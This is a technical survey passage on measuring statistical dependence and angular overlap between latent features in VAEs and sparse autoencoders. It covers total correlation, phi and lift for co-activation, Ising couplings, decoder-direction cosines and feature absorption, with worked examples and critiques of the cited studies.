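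A program that draws images can easily produce suitable data, but photographs and text may contain few examples of the rare combinations of factors. If two balanced binary factors agree in 900 of 1,000 images, each of the two combinations in which they disagree appears in only 50 images. A subset with equal numbers of all four combinations therefore has only 200 images, and chance correlations in it are more than twice as large as in the full set.

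## Statistical dependence and co-activation between features

Researchers can measure how strongly latent features depend on one another without labelling any factors, using only the feature values the encoder produces for many inputs. VAE features take continuous values, so researchers usually estimate their total correlation. SAE features are zero on most inputs, so researchers usually count how often two of them are active together.

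### Total correlation and distance correlation

Averaging mutual information over all pairs of features misses any dependence that appears only among three or more. For example, suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, while z₃ is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Every pair is independent, so the average mutual information is 0, yet any two features determine the third.

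*Total correlation* covers all the features at once:

$$\mathrm{TC}(z)=D_{KL}\Big(p(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j p(z_j)\Big)=\sum_j H(z_j)-H(z).$$

In the example, each of the three features has an entropy of 1 bit, but their joint entropy is 2 bits, so the total correlation is 1 bit. For two features, total correlation equals mutual information. *Auto-Encoding Total Correlation Explanation* (2018) credits the measure to Watanabe, who published it in 1960, and notes that researchers often use it to characterise disentanglement.

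Total correlation is hard to estimate for continuous features because it requires their joint distribution. FactorVAE trains a classifier to distinguish real feature vectors from shuffled ones, in which each feature's value comes from a different image. If the features are independent, shuffling doesn't change their joint distribution, so the classifier can do no better than chance. FactorVAE estimates the total correlation as the average of log[D(z)/(1 − D(z))] over real vectors, where D(z) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that z is real.

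β-TCVAE instead uses formulas that need only a small batch of images. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations*, tested such formulas on artificial data with a known total correlation. One formula generally gave values that were too low. Two versions of another were fairly accurate for fewer than four features, but with more features they overestimated total correlation when the true value was small.

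Locatello and colleagues avoided both approaches. They computed the covariance matrix C of the features over 10,000 images and used the exact formula for a Gaussian distribution with that covariance:

$$\mathrm{TC}=\tfrac12\Big(\ln\prod_j C_{jj}-\ln\det C\Big).$$

A Gaussian fitted to two features with correlation ρ has a total correlation of −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is 0.14 nats at ρ = 0.5 and 0.83 nats at ρ = 0.9. The formula detects only linear dependence, so Locatello and colleagues treat a high value as strong evidence of dependence but don't treat a low value as evidence of independence.

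*Distance correlation* detects dependence of any shape and does not require an estimate of the joint distribution. It is based on whether inputs that differ a lot in one feature also differ a lot in the other. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, give the formula for a batch of N inputs:

1. For the first feature, compute the absolute difference between its values for every pair of inputs. This gives an N-by-N matrix.
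2. Subtract the average of each entry's row and the average of its column, then add the average of the whole matrix. Call the result A.
3. Do the same for the second feature to get B.
4. Compute the distance covariance V of A and B, and divide it by the geometric mean of the values for A with itself and B with itself:

$$V_{AB}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij}},\qquad \text{distance correlation}=\frac{V_{AB}}{\sqrt{V_{AA}V_{BB}}} .$$

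Distance correlation lies between 0 and 1, and for the full distribution it is 0 only if the features are independent. When z₁ is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and z₂ = z₁², the ordinary correlation is 0 but the distance correlation is 0.56. The formula also works for groups of features, with Euclidean distance in place of the absolute difference.

### Independent features that mix factors

All these measures can be zero for a completely entangled encoder. As in the earlier example of sums and differences, rotating two independent standard normal factors by 45 degrees gives the features z₁ = (v₁ + v₂)/√2 and z₂ = (v₂ − v₁)/√2, which are independent but mix both factors equally. Rotating by any other angle also gives independent features, because the joint density of v₁ and v₂ depends only on the distance from the origin, which rotation doesn't change.

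The example works only if the factors are Gaussian and have equal variances. If their variances are 4 and 1, the rotated features have a correlation of −0.6. If each factor is instead −1 or 1 with equal probability, the rotated features are uncorrelated but dependent, because z₂ must be √2 or −√2 when z₁ is 0. Independent component analysis uses this kind of dependence to recover non-Gaussian factors from linear mixtures.

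Encoders can also compute nonlinear mixtures, however, and Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers any independent factors with a probability density. One can extend the Gaussian case to build a transformation that mixes the factors but keeps them independent. It first replaces each factor's value with its percentile, then replaces the percentile with the matching value of a standard normal variable. The factors are now independent Gaussians of equal variance, so rotating them leaves them independent. Reversing the first two steps then restores the original distributions.

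Two independent factors, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, can be mixed into two features that are also independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The mixing converts the factors to the standard normal scale, rotates them by 45 degrees, and converts them back. Factor values of (0.84, 0.50) become (1, 0), then (0.71, −0.71), and finally feature values of (0.76, 0.24). If the second factor rises to 0.84, the feature values become (0.92, 0.50), so changing one factor changes both features even though the features are independent.

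Total correlation, mutual information and distance correlation depend only on the distribution of the features, so a transformation that preserves this distribution does not change them. This is true however accurately they are estimated.

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to SAEs in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*. They say that many sets of decoder directions can explain the same data without further assumptions, and that SAEs trained with different random seeds often learn substantially different sets. For models that process both images and text, they add the assumption that a concept shared by both modalities should have the same average squared activation in each.

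On artificial data that met this assumption, an ordinary SAE matched the true activation patterns with an accuracy of 0.29, while an SAE trained to favour the assumption reached 0.52. On data that violated it, both scored about 0.82. Reconstruction was nearly perfect throughout, so it could not be used to tell which SAE had found the true features.

### Sampled features and mean features

VAEs raise another problem because penalties on total correlation usually apply to the noisy values the model samples for each feature, while most researchers use the encoder's mean as the feature.

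Locatello and colleagues measured the total correlation of both the sampled features and their means. For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, strengthening the penalty lowered the total correlation of the samples on every dataset but substantially raised that of the means. In many of their models, the means were much more dependent on one another than the samples were. DIP-VAE-I was an exception. Its means had a consistently low total correlation because its training directly penalises correlations between them.

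Cheng and colleagues explain the discrepancy with an example of two features whose means are perfectly correlated but have very different variances. The encoder adds noise with a variance of 0.01 to the first feature and 1 to the second.

| | Mean features | Sampled features |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the first feature | 1 | 1.01 |
| Variance of the second feature | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Covariance | 0.1 | 0.1 |
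| Correlation | 1 | 0.10 |
| Total correlation | Infinite | 0.005 nats |

The noise hides nearly all the variation in the second feature, and therefore the dependence. Cheng and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of Gaussian means. If the noise stays between fixed limits above zero, the total correlation of the samples has an upper bound that stays the same however dependent the means are. To prevent this, they also penalise the variance of the noise, which keeps the samples close to the means. In their experiments, this gave means with a much lower total correlation.

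The second feature in the example is almost switched off, and such features appear to account for much of the dependence in trained models. Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, separated active features from switched-off ones. In β-VAEs and a related model, the average absolute correlation between the means of two active features was only 0.03 to 0.04. It was 0.17 to 0.23 when at least one feature was switched off. Correlation ignores scale, so the tiny variations in switched-off features count as much as large ones. A high total correlation of the means can therefore come mostly from features that the decoder barely uses.

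Leaving out the switched-off features solves this only if they carry no information, which isn't always true. Clapham and colleagues trained a β-VAE with 128 features on dSprites, and 118 of them switched off. Giving a classifier the rescaled means of those 118 features along with the active features raised its accuracy in predicting position by 18 to 22 percentage points. In their tests with sampled values, switched-off features predicted labels no better than chance. A report of total correlation should therefore state whether it uses means or samples, and whether it includes the switched-off features.

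Cheng and colleagues conclude from Locatello and colleagues' results that disentanglement does not appear to correlate with the total correlation of either the samples or the means.

### Co-activation of sparse features

For an SAE, the simplest data are counts of active features. Suppose a researcher runs n tokens of text through a language model. Feature i's *firing rate* pᵢ is the share of tokens on which it is active, and the *co-activation rate* pᵢⱼ of features i and j is the share on which both are active. If the features fire independently, pᵢⱼ equals pᵢpⱼ. Two measures compare the actual rate with this expected one:

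$$\mathrm{lift}=\frac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,p_j},\qquad \varphi=\frac{p_{ij}-p_i\,p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}} .$$

Lift is 1 for independent features, above 1 if they fire together more often than expected, and below 1 if less often. Its logarithm is the *pointwise mutual information*. The *phi coefficient* φ is the Pearson correlation between the two features' on/off values, so it is 0 for independent features. Neither lift nor φ accounts for how strongly the features fire.

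Many analyses instead use raw co-activation, either as a count or as the cosine similarity between the features' on/off values, pᵢⱼ/√(pᵢpⱼ). This cosine is computed without subtracting the averages, and it is a different quantity from the cosine similarity between the features' decoder directions.

If two independent features each fire on half of all tokens, both are active on a quarter of tokens. Their lift is 1 and their φ is 0, but their cosine is 0.5, so raw co-activation makes them look related. In general, the cosine of two independent features is √(pᵢpⱼ), which depends only on how often each one fires.

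| Firing rates | Relation | Co-activation rate | Lift | φ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | Independent | 25% | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10% and 5% | Independent | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 10% and 5% | Second fires only with the first | 5% | 10 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 10% and 0.1% | Second fires only with the first | 0.1% | 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50% and 50% | Never fire together | 0% | 0 | −1 | 0 |
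| 1% and 1% | Never fire together | 0% | 0 | −0.01 | 0 |

The error matters less for rare features, since the independent pair with rates of 10% and 5% has a cosine of only 0.07. But some SAE features fire often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) defines dense features as those active on more than 10% of tokens. Any two independent dense features have a cosine above 0.1. This is higher than the cosine of the pair in the fourth row, even though the second feature in that pair never fires without the first.

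Phi also has a weakness, because its possible range depends on the firing rates. In the fourth row it is only 0.09, since the first feature fires a hundred times as often as the second. When two rare features exclude each other, phi is close to its value for independent features, as in the last row, where it is −0.01. Lift detects both patterns but is unstable when features are rare. If two features each fire on one token in 10,000, the expected number of co-activations in a million tokens is 0.01, so a single chance co-activation gives a lift of 100.

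### Most pairs are too rare to measure

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) show how severe this problem is in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*. They compared features in adjacent layers of the 12-layer language model GPT-2 small, using SAEs with 24,576 features per layer, which gives about 604 million feature pairs for each pair of adjacent layers. To avoid spurious correlations, they treated features with 10 or fewer co-activations as never firing together. By this measure, at least 96% of the pairs between layers 4 and 5 never fired together in 2 million tokens, and 86% never did in 10 million.

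These figures do not show that most features exclude each other. Two independent features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens should fire together about twice in 2 million tokens and ten times in 10 million. They would typically count as "never" firing together in the smaller sample, and often in the larger one too.

Balcells and colleagues chose 10 million tokens for their analysis after finding that the Pearson correlations differed by only 0.0002 on average from those computed on 100 million. But that average includes a huge number of pairs with correlations near zero in both samples, so it is weak evidence that the correlation for a particular rare pair is reliable. A researcher who ranks pairs by lift or φ should set a minimum on the *expected* number of co-activations, because a minimum on the observed number would discard pairs that activate together less often than chance predicts.

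### Average phi as a training result

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, uses the average absolute value of φ to evaluate an entire SAE. The paper aims to produce features that each represent one concept. It trains a second, smaller SAE to reconstruct the decoder directions of the main one, and penalises the main SAE for directions that are easy to reconstruct:

$$\text{penalty for feature } i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|w_i-\hat w_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

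Here wᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, ŵᵢ is the second SAE's reconstruction of it, and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction error grows. A direction that the second SAE can reconstruct from a few shared parts has a penalty near 1.

Levinson trained the SAEs on GPT-2 large and measured φ on 35 million new tokens. Each SAE had 20,480 features, with an average of 64 active per token. At the best settings, the average |φ| over about 209 million pairs was 7.5% lower than for an ordinary SAE, while reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. The strongest penalty instead raised the average |φ| by 3% to 4%.

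The 7.5% reduction probably overstates the effect. The ordinary SAE used for the comparison had an average |φ| of 0.00227, against about 0.00210 with the penalty. Four other ordinary SAEs averaged 0.00215, with a spread of only 0.00001. Compared with those four, the reduction is about 2%. Levinson also reports an extremely significant result from a test over all pairs of features, but this test ignores differences between training runs, which can be large, as the gap between the first ordinary SAE and the other four shows.

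A lower average is also hard to interpret. With 64 of 20,480 features active at a time, the typical firing rate is 0.3%. Two features that each fire at that rate but never together have a φ of −0.003, which is larger in magnitude than the average. The average |φ| may therefore reflect features that fire together less often than chance as much as features that fire together more often. Levinson attributes the many small correlations to features that blend several concepts, but a feature for chemistry and one for football would also have a small negative correlation, because few texts discuss both.

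A separate test gives the method some support. In this test, a language model uses a description of a feature to tell a real text example from one with altered tokens. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, although only 51.6% of matched features improved.

Results were mixed in individual cases. The ordinary SAE had a single feature for the word "too", while the new SAE had separate features for the senses "excessively" and "also". The original feature scored 0.73, and the new ones scored 0.68 and 0.17. In a scan of only 5 million tokens on Gemma 2 9B, a larger model, the effects on φ were small and inconsistent.

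### Direct and indirect coupling

Two features can fire together only because each tends to fire with a third. A feature for wine and one for reservations might be correlated because both appear in texts about restaurants. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, separate such indirect links from direct ones with an *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. Each feature has a state sᵢ, which is 1 if the feature is active and −1 if it is not, and the probability of a whole pattern of states is

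$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The numbers hᵢ account for how often each feature fires. The *couplings* Jᵢⱼ describe how two features affect each other's probability of firing when the others are held fixed.

In the restaurant example, suppose the couplings between wine and restaurants and between restaurants and reservations are both 0.5, the coupling between wine and reservations is 0, and every h is 0. Each coupled pair then has a correlation of tanh(0.5), or about 0.46. Wine and reservations also have a correlation of tanh(0.5)², or about 0.21, because both are coupled to restaurants. Phi for wine and reservations would therefore be 0.21, while a correctly fitted Ising model would give them a coupling of 0.

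This works only if the shared cause is among the features. If the SAE had no feature for restaurants, the model would have to represent the same co-activations as a direct coupling between wine and reservations. A complete model of an SAE with 32,768 features would also need about 537 million couplings, most of them between features that rarely fire together.

Bhalla and colleagues use the couplings to study concepts with many ordered values, such as temperature, years or days of the week. A language model often represents such a concept along a curve in its activations, which a single decoder direction cannot cover. They describe two ways in which a group of SAE features can represent the curve, and the couplings have opposite signs:

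- In *capture*, the same few features are active for every value, and their strengths together give the position on the curve. The couplings are mostly positive.
- In *tiling*, each feature covers part of the curve, such as a single day of the week. The features rarely fire together, so the couplings are strongly negative.

In the state between these two, which they call *dilution*, many redundant features overlap and the couplings have mixed signs. The SAEs they trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B were in this state. Among the features for years, some fired on a particular final digit and so recurred every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

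In tiling, features can be strongly dependent without being entangled. A feature for Monday and one for Tuesday may each respond to exactly one day. They are still dependent, because a token that refers to Monday seldom also refers to Tuesday.

Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of finding features that belong to the same concept. They took three features each for colours, days and temperature, and checked whether each measure separated the three groups. Ising couplings and the conditional co-activation rate (how often one feature fires when the other does) separated them most cleanly. Pearson correlation and the angle between decoder directions failed to separate them, and pointwise mutual information was not among the best. The test used only nine features, and it doesn't show that the Ising model is worth the extra computation, since the conditional rate is a simple ratio of counts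 and did about as well.

The method did find new structure when they applied it to a whole SAE. It recovered groups of features for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as one they had not looked for that represents degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They warn that grouping features afterwards in this way is unreliable, because features that respond to several things blur the pattern of co-activation.

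### Effective rank of co-activation

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, summarise co-activation across a whole SAE in one number. They collect the feature values for all inputs in a matrix Z, with one row per input and one column per feature, and compute ZᵀZ. Each entry of this matrix is large if two features are often active together. The *effective rank* is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k \lambda_k\ln\lambda_k\Big),$$

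where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of ZᵀZ, scaled to add up to 1. For two features with identical values, the effective rank is 1. For two that are never active together and have equal average squares, it is 2.

As Costa and colleagues allowed more features to be active at once, the effective rank soon stopped rising in ordinary SAEs but kept rising in their own design, which selects features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. They interpret this as a sign that their SAE combines features in more varied ways.

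However, the effective rank does not measure independence. Two independent on/off features that each fire half the time have scaled eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, which gives an effective rank of 1.75. Two features that each fire half the time but never together have an effective rank of 2, although each one determines the other. This bias arises because ZᵀZ, like the cosine, does not subtract the averages. For features that fire on 1% of tokens or less, the effective rank is almost the same whether they are independent or never fire together.

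### What dependence can mean

Two features may be statistically dependent because they follow separate concepts that occur together in the data. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) attributes high co-occurrence to correlated or mixed concepts and shows that too much of it can prevent an SAE from learning the right features. For the training method it studies, the limit is about 1/√n for n true features. In an experiment with 256 features, a clear sign of successful learning appeared only when co-occurrence was below this limit of about 0.06.

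If the concepts are correlated, forcing their features to be independent may be the wrong goal. Müller and Berens tested independence penalties on chest X-rays. They trained one group of latent features to detect fluid around the lungs and another to detect the patient's sex. In 95% of the training images, the two labels were paired in the same way, so a network could use sex as a shortcut for the diagnosis. The table shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict sex from the diagnosis features, where 50% is ideal. It also gives the AUROC of the diagnosis on test images in which the correlation was reversed.

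| Training | Sex predicted from diagnosis features | Diagnosis, reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 46% |
| Distance correlation penalty | 76% | 49% |
| Rare combinations repeated to balance the data | 67% | 84% |
| Balanced data and distance correlation penalty | 54% | 85% |
| Mutual information penalty | 52% | 85% |

The distance correlation penalty had little effect on the original data, probably because features that perfectly predict two correlated labels are also dependent, so reducing their dependence conflicts with accurate prediction. Balancing the data made the labels independent and removed this conflict. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the mutual information penalty worked without balancing.

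Müller and Berens also tried a penalty called *maximum mean discrepancy*, which performed poorly. Their version compares the distribution of one group of features with that of the other. Two identical groups would receive almost no penalty despite being completely dependent, so it does not test independence. With this penalty and balanced data, a classifier could predict the line thickness of handwritten digits with 98% accuracy from the features meant for the digit, compared with 80% after ordinary training.

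Another explanation is that an SAE has divided one concept among several features. The dependence can then be positive or negative. Near-duplicates fire together and have a high φ, while features for different values of one concept, such as the days of the week, exclude each other. If features that exclude each other are rare, their φ is close to zero, so a search for high φ will find the near-duplicates but miss these features.

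Features may also form a hierarchy, in which a specific feature fires only when a more general one does. Conditional rates can show which feature is more general, but symmetric measures such as φ and lift cannot. If an animal feature fires on 10% of tokens and a sheep feature fires on 0.1%, always together with the animal feature, then the animal feature fires on 100% of the tokens where the sheep feature does, while the sheep feature fires on 1% of the tokens where the animal feature does.

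Balcells and colleagues apply this idea to features in successive layers. They measure how *necessary* an earlier feature is for a later one by how often the earlier one was active when the later one fired. Two layer 1 features were at least 99.9% necessary for a layer 2 feature for Estonia: one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially in Estonia. They also found a feature for the word "evidence" in general and, two layers later, one specifically for evidence in court.

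Co-activation counts can miss a hierarchy between features in a single SAE. Training sometimes produces a general feature that stays off when a more specific one fires, which researchers call feature absorption. For example, if an animal feature stayed off whenever a sheep feature fired, the two would never fire together, and their counts would look like those of two unrelated rare concepts.

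## Angles between feature directions

Every SAE feature has a decoder direction, and a researcher can compare the directions of thousands of features without running any text through the model. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Under this proxy, features count as disentangled when their directions are perpendicular, because changing the value of one feature then doesn't move the activation along the direction of the other.

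### Three versions of the average cosine

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, average the absolute cosine over all pairs of an SAE's h features:

$$c_{\mathrm{dec}}=\frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(w_i,w_j)\right| .$$

Here wᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, and lower values are better.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, apply the same idea to *concept activation vectors*. Such a vector is the direction in a network's activations that points from inputs without a labelled concept, such as a beard, to inputs with it. For n concepts with vectors c₁, …, cₙ, the orthogonality score of concept i is

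$$O_i = 1-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\left|\cos(c_i,c_j)\right| .$$

Its average over all concepts is 1 minus the average absolute cosine.

In *CBM-Bench*, a suite of measures for concept bottleneck models, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) replace |cos| in this formula with max(0, cos), so only positive cosines lower the score. They call the result a check for geometric redundancy and warn against reading it as a measure of what the features mean.

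The table compares the versions on sets of three directions.

| Three directions | Average absolute cosine | Positive-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular to one another | 0 | 1 |
| In one plane, 120 degrees apart | 0.50 | 1 |
| Two the same, one opposite | 1 | 0.67 |
| All the same | 1 | 0 |

A search for duplicate features can reasonably ignore negative cosines. SAE feature activations are never negative, so two features with opposite directions push the model's activation vector in opposite ways, and neither can replace the other.

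However, these averages are poor at detecting a few duplicate features. Even if every one of 8,192 features had an exact twin, the average would change by only about 0.0001, because each feature would have a cosine of 1 with just one of the 8,191 others. Random directions also score well when there are many dimensions. In 768 dimensions, their average absolute cosine is about 0.03 and their positive-only score is about 0.99.

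As expected, all three SAE-based image models in CBM-Bench scored high. The two with scores closest to 1 used *Matryoshka SAEs*, which train nested groups of features so that each group can reconstruct the input by itself. Features in these two models also tended to respond to more uniform image regions, but three models are too few to establish a link with the scores.

### How mixing raises the average

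Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the average cosine detects one kind of entanglement. Suppose the true features have perpendicular directions f₁, …, f_h, and another feature g, perpendicular to all of them, often occurs with them. An SAE that learns each fᵢ separately has an average cosine of 0. In a mixed SAE, some directions also contain part of g:

$$w_i=\sqrt{1-\gamma_i^2}\,f_i+\gamma_i\,g .$$

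When we take the dot product of two of these directions, only the shared term remains, so cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) = γᵢγⱼ. The average absolute cosine is therefore above 0 whenever at least two features contain some of g. If γ is 0.3 for all features, every cosine is 0.09. If γ is 0.3 for one feature and −0.3 for another, their cosine is −0.09, which the positive-only score excludes.

The proof works only if the directions share an extra feature. If each direction contained a different one, all the cosines would still be 0, even though every SAE feature mixed two concepts.

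It also assumes that the true features are perpendicular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that real features overlap slightly, but expect systematic mixing to outweigh this noise in most cases. Whether it does depends on the mixing strength, γ. In 768 dimensions, a γ of 0.3 produces cosines about three times the typical random value, while a γ of 0.1 produces cosines of only 0.01, which is below that value.

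### Finding the right sparsity

So far, the measure has mainly been used to choose an SAE's *L0*, the average number of features active on each input. If L0 is below the true number, training favors mixing features that occur together.

Suppose two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, each have strength 1 when active. f₁ is active alone on 40% of inputs, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the remaining 20%. An SAE has two features but can use only one at a time. If its directions match the true ones, it reconstructs f₁ perfectly when f₁ is active alone but misses one feature when both are active, so its average squared error is 0.4. If its first direction instead points along 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂, the average error falls to 0.15. Training therefore favours the mixed direction, which raises the cosine between the SAE's two directions from 0 to 0.55.

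Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested SAEs on data with five features, with an average of two active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Four of its features acquired a component of the fifth. This component was positive for features that tended to occur with the fifth and negative for those that tended not to. They suggest that a language model's feature for French poetry could similarly acquire a meaningless negative component of its Harry Potter feature.

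They also trained SAEs on 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. The average cosine was lowest when the L0 was 11. It was still lowest at roughly that value when they put the 50 features into 40 dimensions, where the true directions had to overlap. Reconstruction error was misleading, because at an L0 of 5 the trained SAE had a lower error (2.73) than an SAE given the true directions (4.88).

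Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so the average cosine was compared with *sparse probing* results for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Sparse probing tests how well a few SAE features predict labels. Across more than 100 tasks, probing performance peaked at an L0 of around 200, just above the range where the average cosine rose sharply. Most of the public SAEs surveyed had an L0 below 100.

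The curve for Llama had a clear minimum, but one curve for Gemma was nearly flat over a wide range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend the measure mainly for ruling out an L0 that is much too low, and as one signal among several. These results support using the measure to compare SAEs of the same size trained on the same activations, but do not establish what value a good SAE should have.

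### Directions that cannot or should not be perpendicular

A space with m dimensions has room for at most m perpendicular directions, and SAEs usually have many more features than that. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, use a result called the Welch bound to quantify the minimum overlap. For n directions, with n greater than m, it implies that the average squared cosine over all pairs is at least

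$$\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)} .$$

The mean squared cosine between pairs of n directions in d dimensions is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). For three directions in a plane, this bound is 1/4, which directions 120 degrees apart achieve. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the square root of the bound is 0.035. Random directions have a root-mean-square cosine of 0.036, so they are already almost as close to perpendicular, on average, as possible. A low average cosine therefore doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has learned anything.

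Related concepts may also have similar directions in the model itself. Bhalla and colleagues found that language models often represent ordered values along a curve. If a model placed the twelve months evenly around a circle, the directions for neighbouring months would have a cosine of 0.87. An accurate SAE with one feature per month would reproduce those angles, but the measure would count them as entanglement.

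Perpendicular directions can still mix features. If two features lie along perpendicular directions, rotating both directions by 45 degrees keeps them perpendicular, but each then mixes the two features equally. Tests of statistical independence also fail to detect this rotation.

### Absorption: a correct direction with the wrong activity

Angles can partly reveal feature absorption, in which a general feature stays off when a more specific one is active. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues produced absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024) using four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, each with strength 1. Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the four features activated independently, a sparse autoencoder with four latents recovered them perfectly.

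They then let feature 1 be active only when feature 0 was. The SAE feature for feature 0 still had the correct direction, but it now stayed off whenever feature 1 was present. A second SAE feature, whose direction combined features 0 and 1, was active on those inputs instead. This arrangement reconstructs the input just as well with one active feature instead of two. If decoder directions have length 1, it also lowers the sum of the feature values from 2 to 1.41.

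The two SAE directions have a cosine of 0.71, which raises the average over the six pairs from 0 to 0.12. The average therefore reveals the problem in this small example, but one such pair would barely change the average over the 134 million pairs in an SAE with 16,384 features. The angle also can't show that the first feature misses 20% of the inputs it should respond to, since its direction is exactly right. Without the true directions, a cosine of 0.71 could equally mean that the model represents the specific and general concepts with similar directions.

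Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One feature was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction a classifier had found for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's. However, it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Two features can therefore overlap heavily in what they contribute even when one has a small cosine with the direction they share.

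### Beards, neckties and a penalty on the angle

Correlations in the data affect the angles between concept activation vectors. Erogullari and colleagues computed these vectors for the 40 attributes in CelebA, using the last convolutional layers of two image classifiers. The vectors for attributes that often occur together, such as beard and necktie, had similar directions. They also used FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds, and arranged the images so that 70% of the birds with a given beak type had a particular tail type.

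They then adjusted all the vectors together, adding a penalty to the original objective:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{CAV}}+\alpha\left\|CC^{\top}-I\right\|_F^2 .$$

The rows of C are the concept vectors, so the penalty is zero when they have length 1 and are all perpendicular. L_CAV keeps each vector close to the direction that best fits its own labels. After 300 rounds of training, the vectors were perpendicular or nearly so on both datasets.

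The vectors' average AUROC ended only slightly lower, but the change varied by concept. On one network, AUROC rose the most for "pale skin" and fell the most for "young."

The penalty also changed the concepts' attribution maps. Erogullari and colleagues computed the maps with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which passes a score back through the network and divides it at each layer among the inputs that contributed to it. Before the adjustment, the map for "blond hair" had negative values on neckties, and the map for "necktie" had negative values on hair. Afterwards, each map had much less relevance in the other concept's region.

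One would expect this if the original vectors were mixtures. The method divides a score the same way for every concept vector, so the map for u₁ − 0.5u₂ is the map for u₁ minus half the map for u₂. Removing the second part removes its region from the map. The effect is visible because hair and neckties are in different places. Perpendicular vectors for a beard and a moustache could still have overlapping maps.

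### Does the penalty reveal separate concepts or impose them?

Suppose a network represents two concepts along perpendicular directions u₁ and u₂, and its activation is t₁u₁ + t₂u₂, where each label t is 1 or −1 equally often. Erogullari and colleagues' original method fits each concept separately, which gives

$$c_1=u_1+\rho\,u_2,\qquad c_2=\rho\,u_1+u_2,$$

where ρ is the correlation between the labels. If the labels agree in 75% of images, ρ is 0.5 and the cosine between the vectors is 0.8. Turning both vectors apart by the same angle until they are perpendicular recovers u₁ and u₂ exactly. In this case the penalty reveals the network's own directions.

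Now suppose the labels are independent but the network's two directions do have a cosine of 0.8. The fitted vectors are already correct, and the angle between them is the same as before. Making them perpendicular turns each one about 27 degrees away from its correct direction.

The angle cannot distinguish these cases, and a high AUROC on correlated attributes may not either. Balanced data provides a better test, as it does for factor-based scores. With equal numbers of all four label combinations, the cosine between newly fitted vectors would fall to 0 in the first case and stay at 0.8 in the second.

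Erogullari and colleagues come closest to such a test in an experiment with artificial marks. They added a timestamp to 40% of the images of blond people and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. The original timestamp vector's map highlighted the box as well as the timestamp, while the perpendicular vector's map concentrated on the timestamp. The two marks are certainly separate concepts, and the penalty helped to isolate one of them, but nobody knows the correct angle between "young" and "grey hair".

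Erogullari and colleagues expect a very large penalty weight α to produce random perpendicular directions, and AUROC did drop sharply at high values of α.

Miller and colleagues made feature directions more perpendicular by penalising the squared cosines between the 65,536 decoder directions of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They then fixed those directions and trained the language model to work with them. Overlap was highest without the penalty, so the features did not become nearly perpendicular on their own. With the penalty, accuracy on school mathematics problems hardly changed, and swapping one feature for another disturbed the rest of the output less. These results show that a model can adapt to nearly perpendicular features, but they don't show that the original model had them.

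### Overlap that single directions hide

Many concepts take more than one direction to represent. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, studied gender (two labels) and profession (28 labels) in the vectors that the language model BERT produces for short biographies. For each concept, they estimated a *subspace*, the set of all combinations of one or more directions, and trained classifiers on the parts of each vector inside and outside it. If the subspace is disentangled from another concept, classifiers should not be able to predict that concept from the part inside, and should predict it as well from the part outside as from the whole vector.

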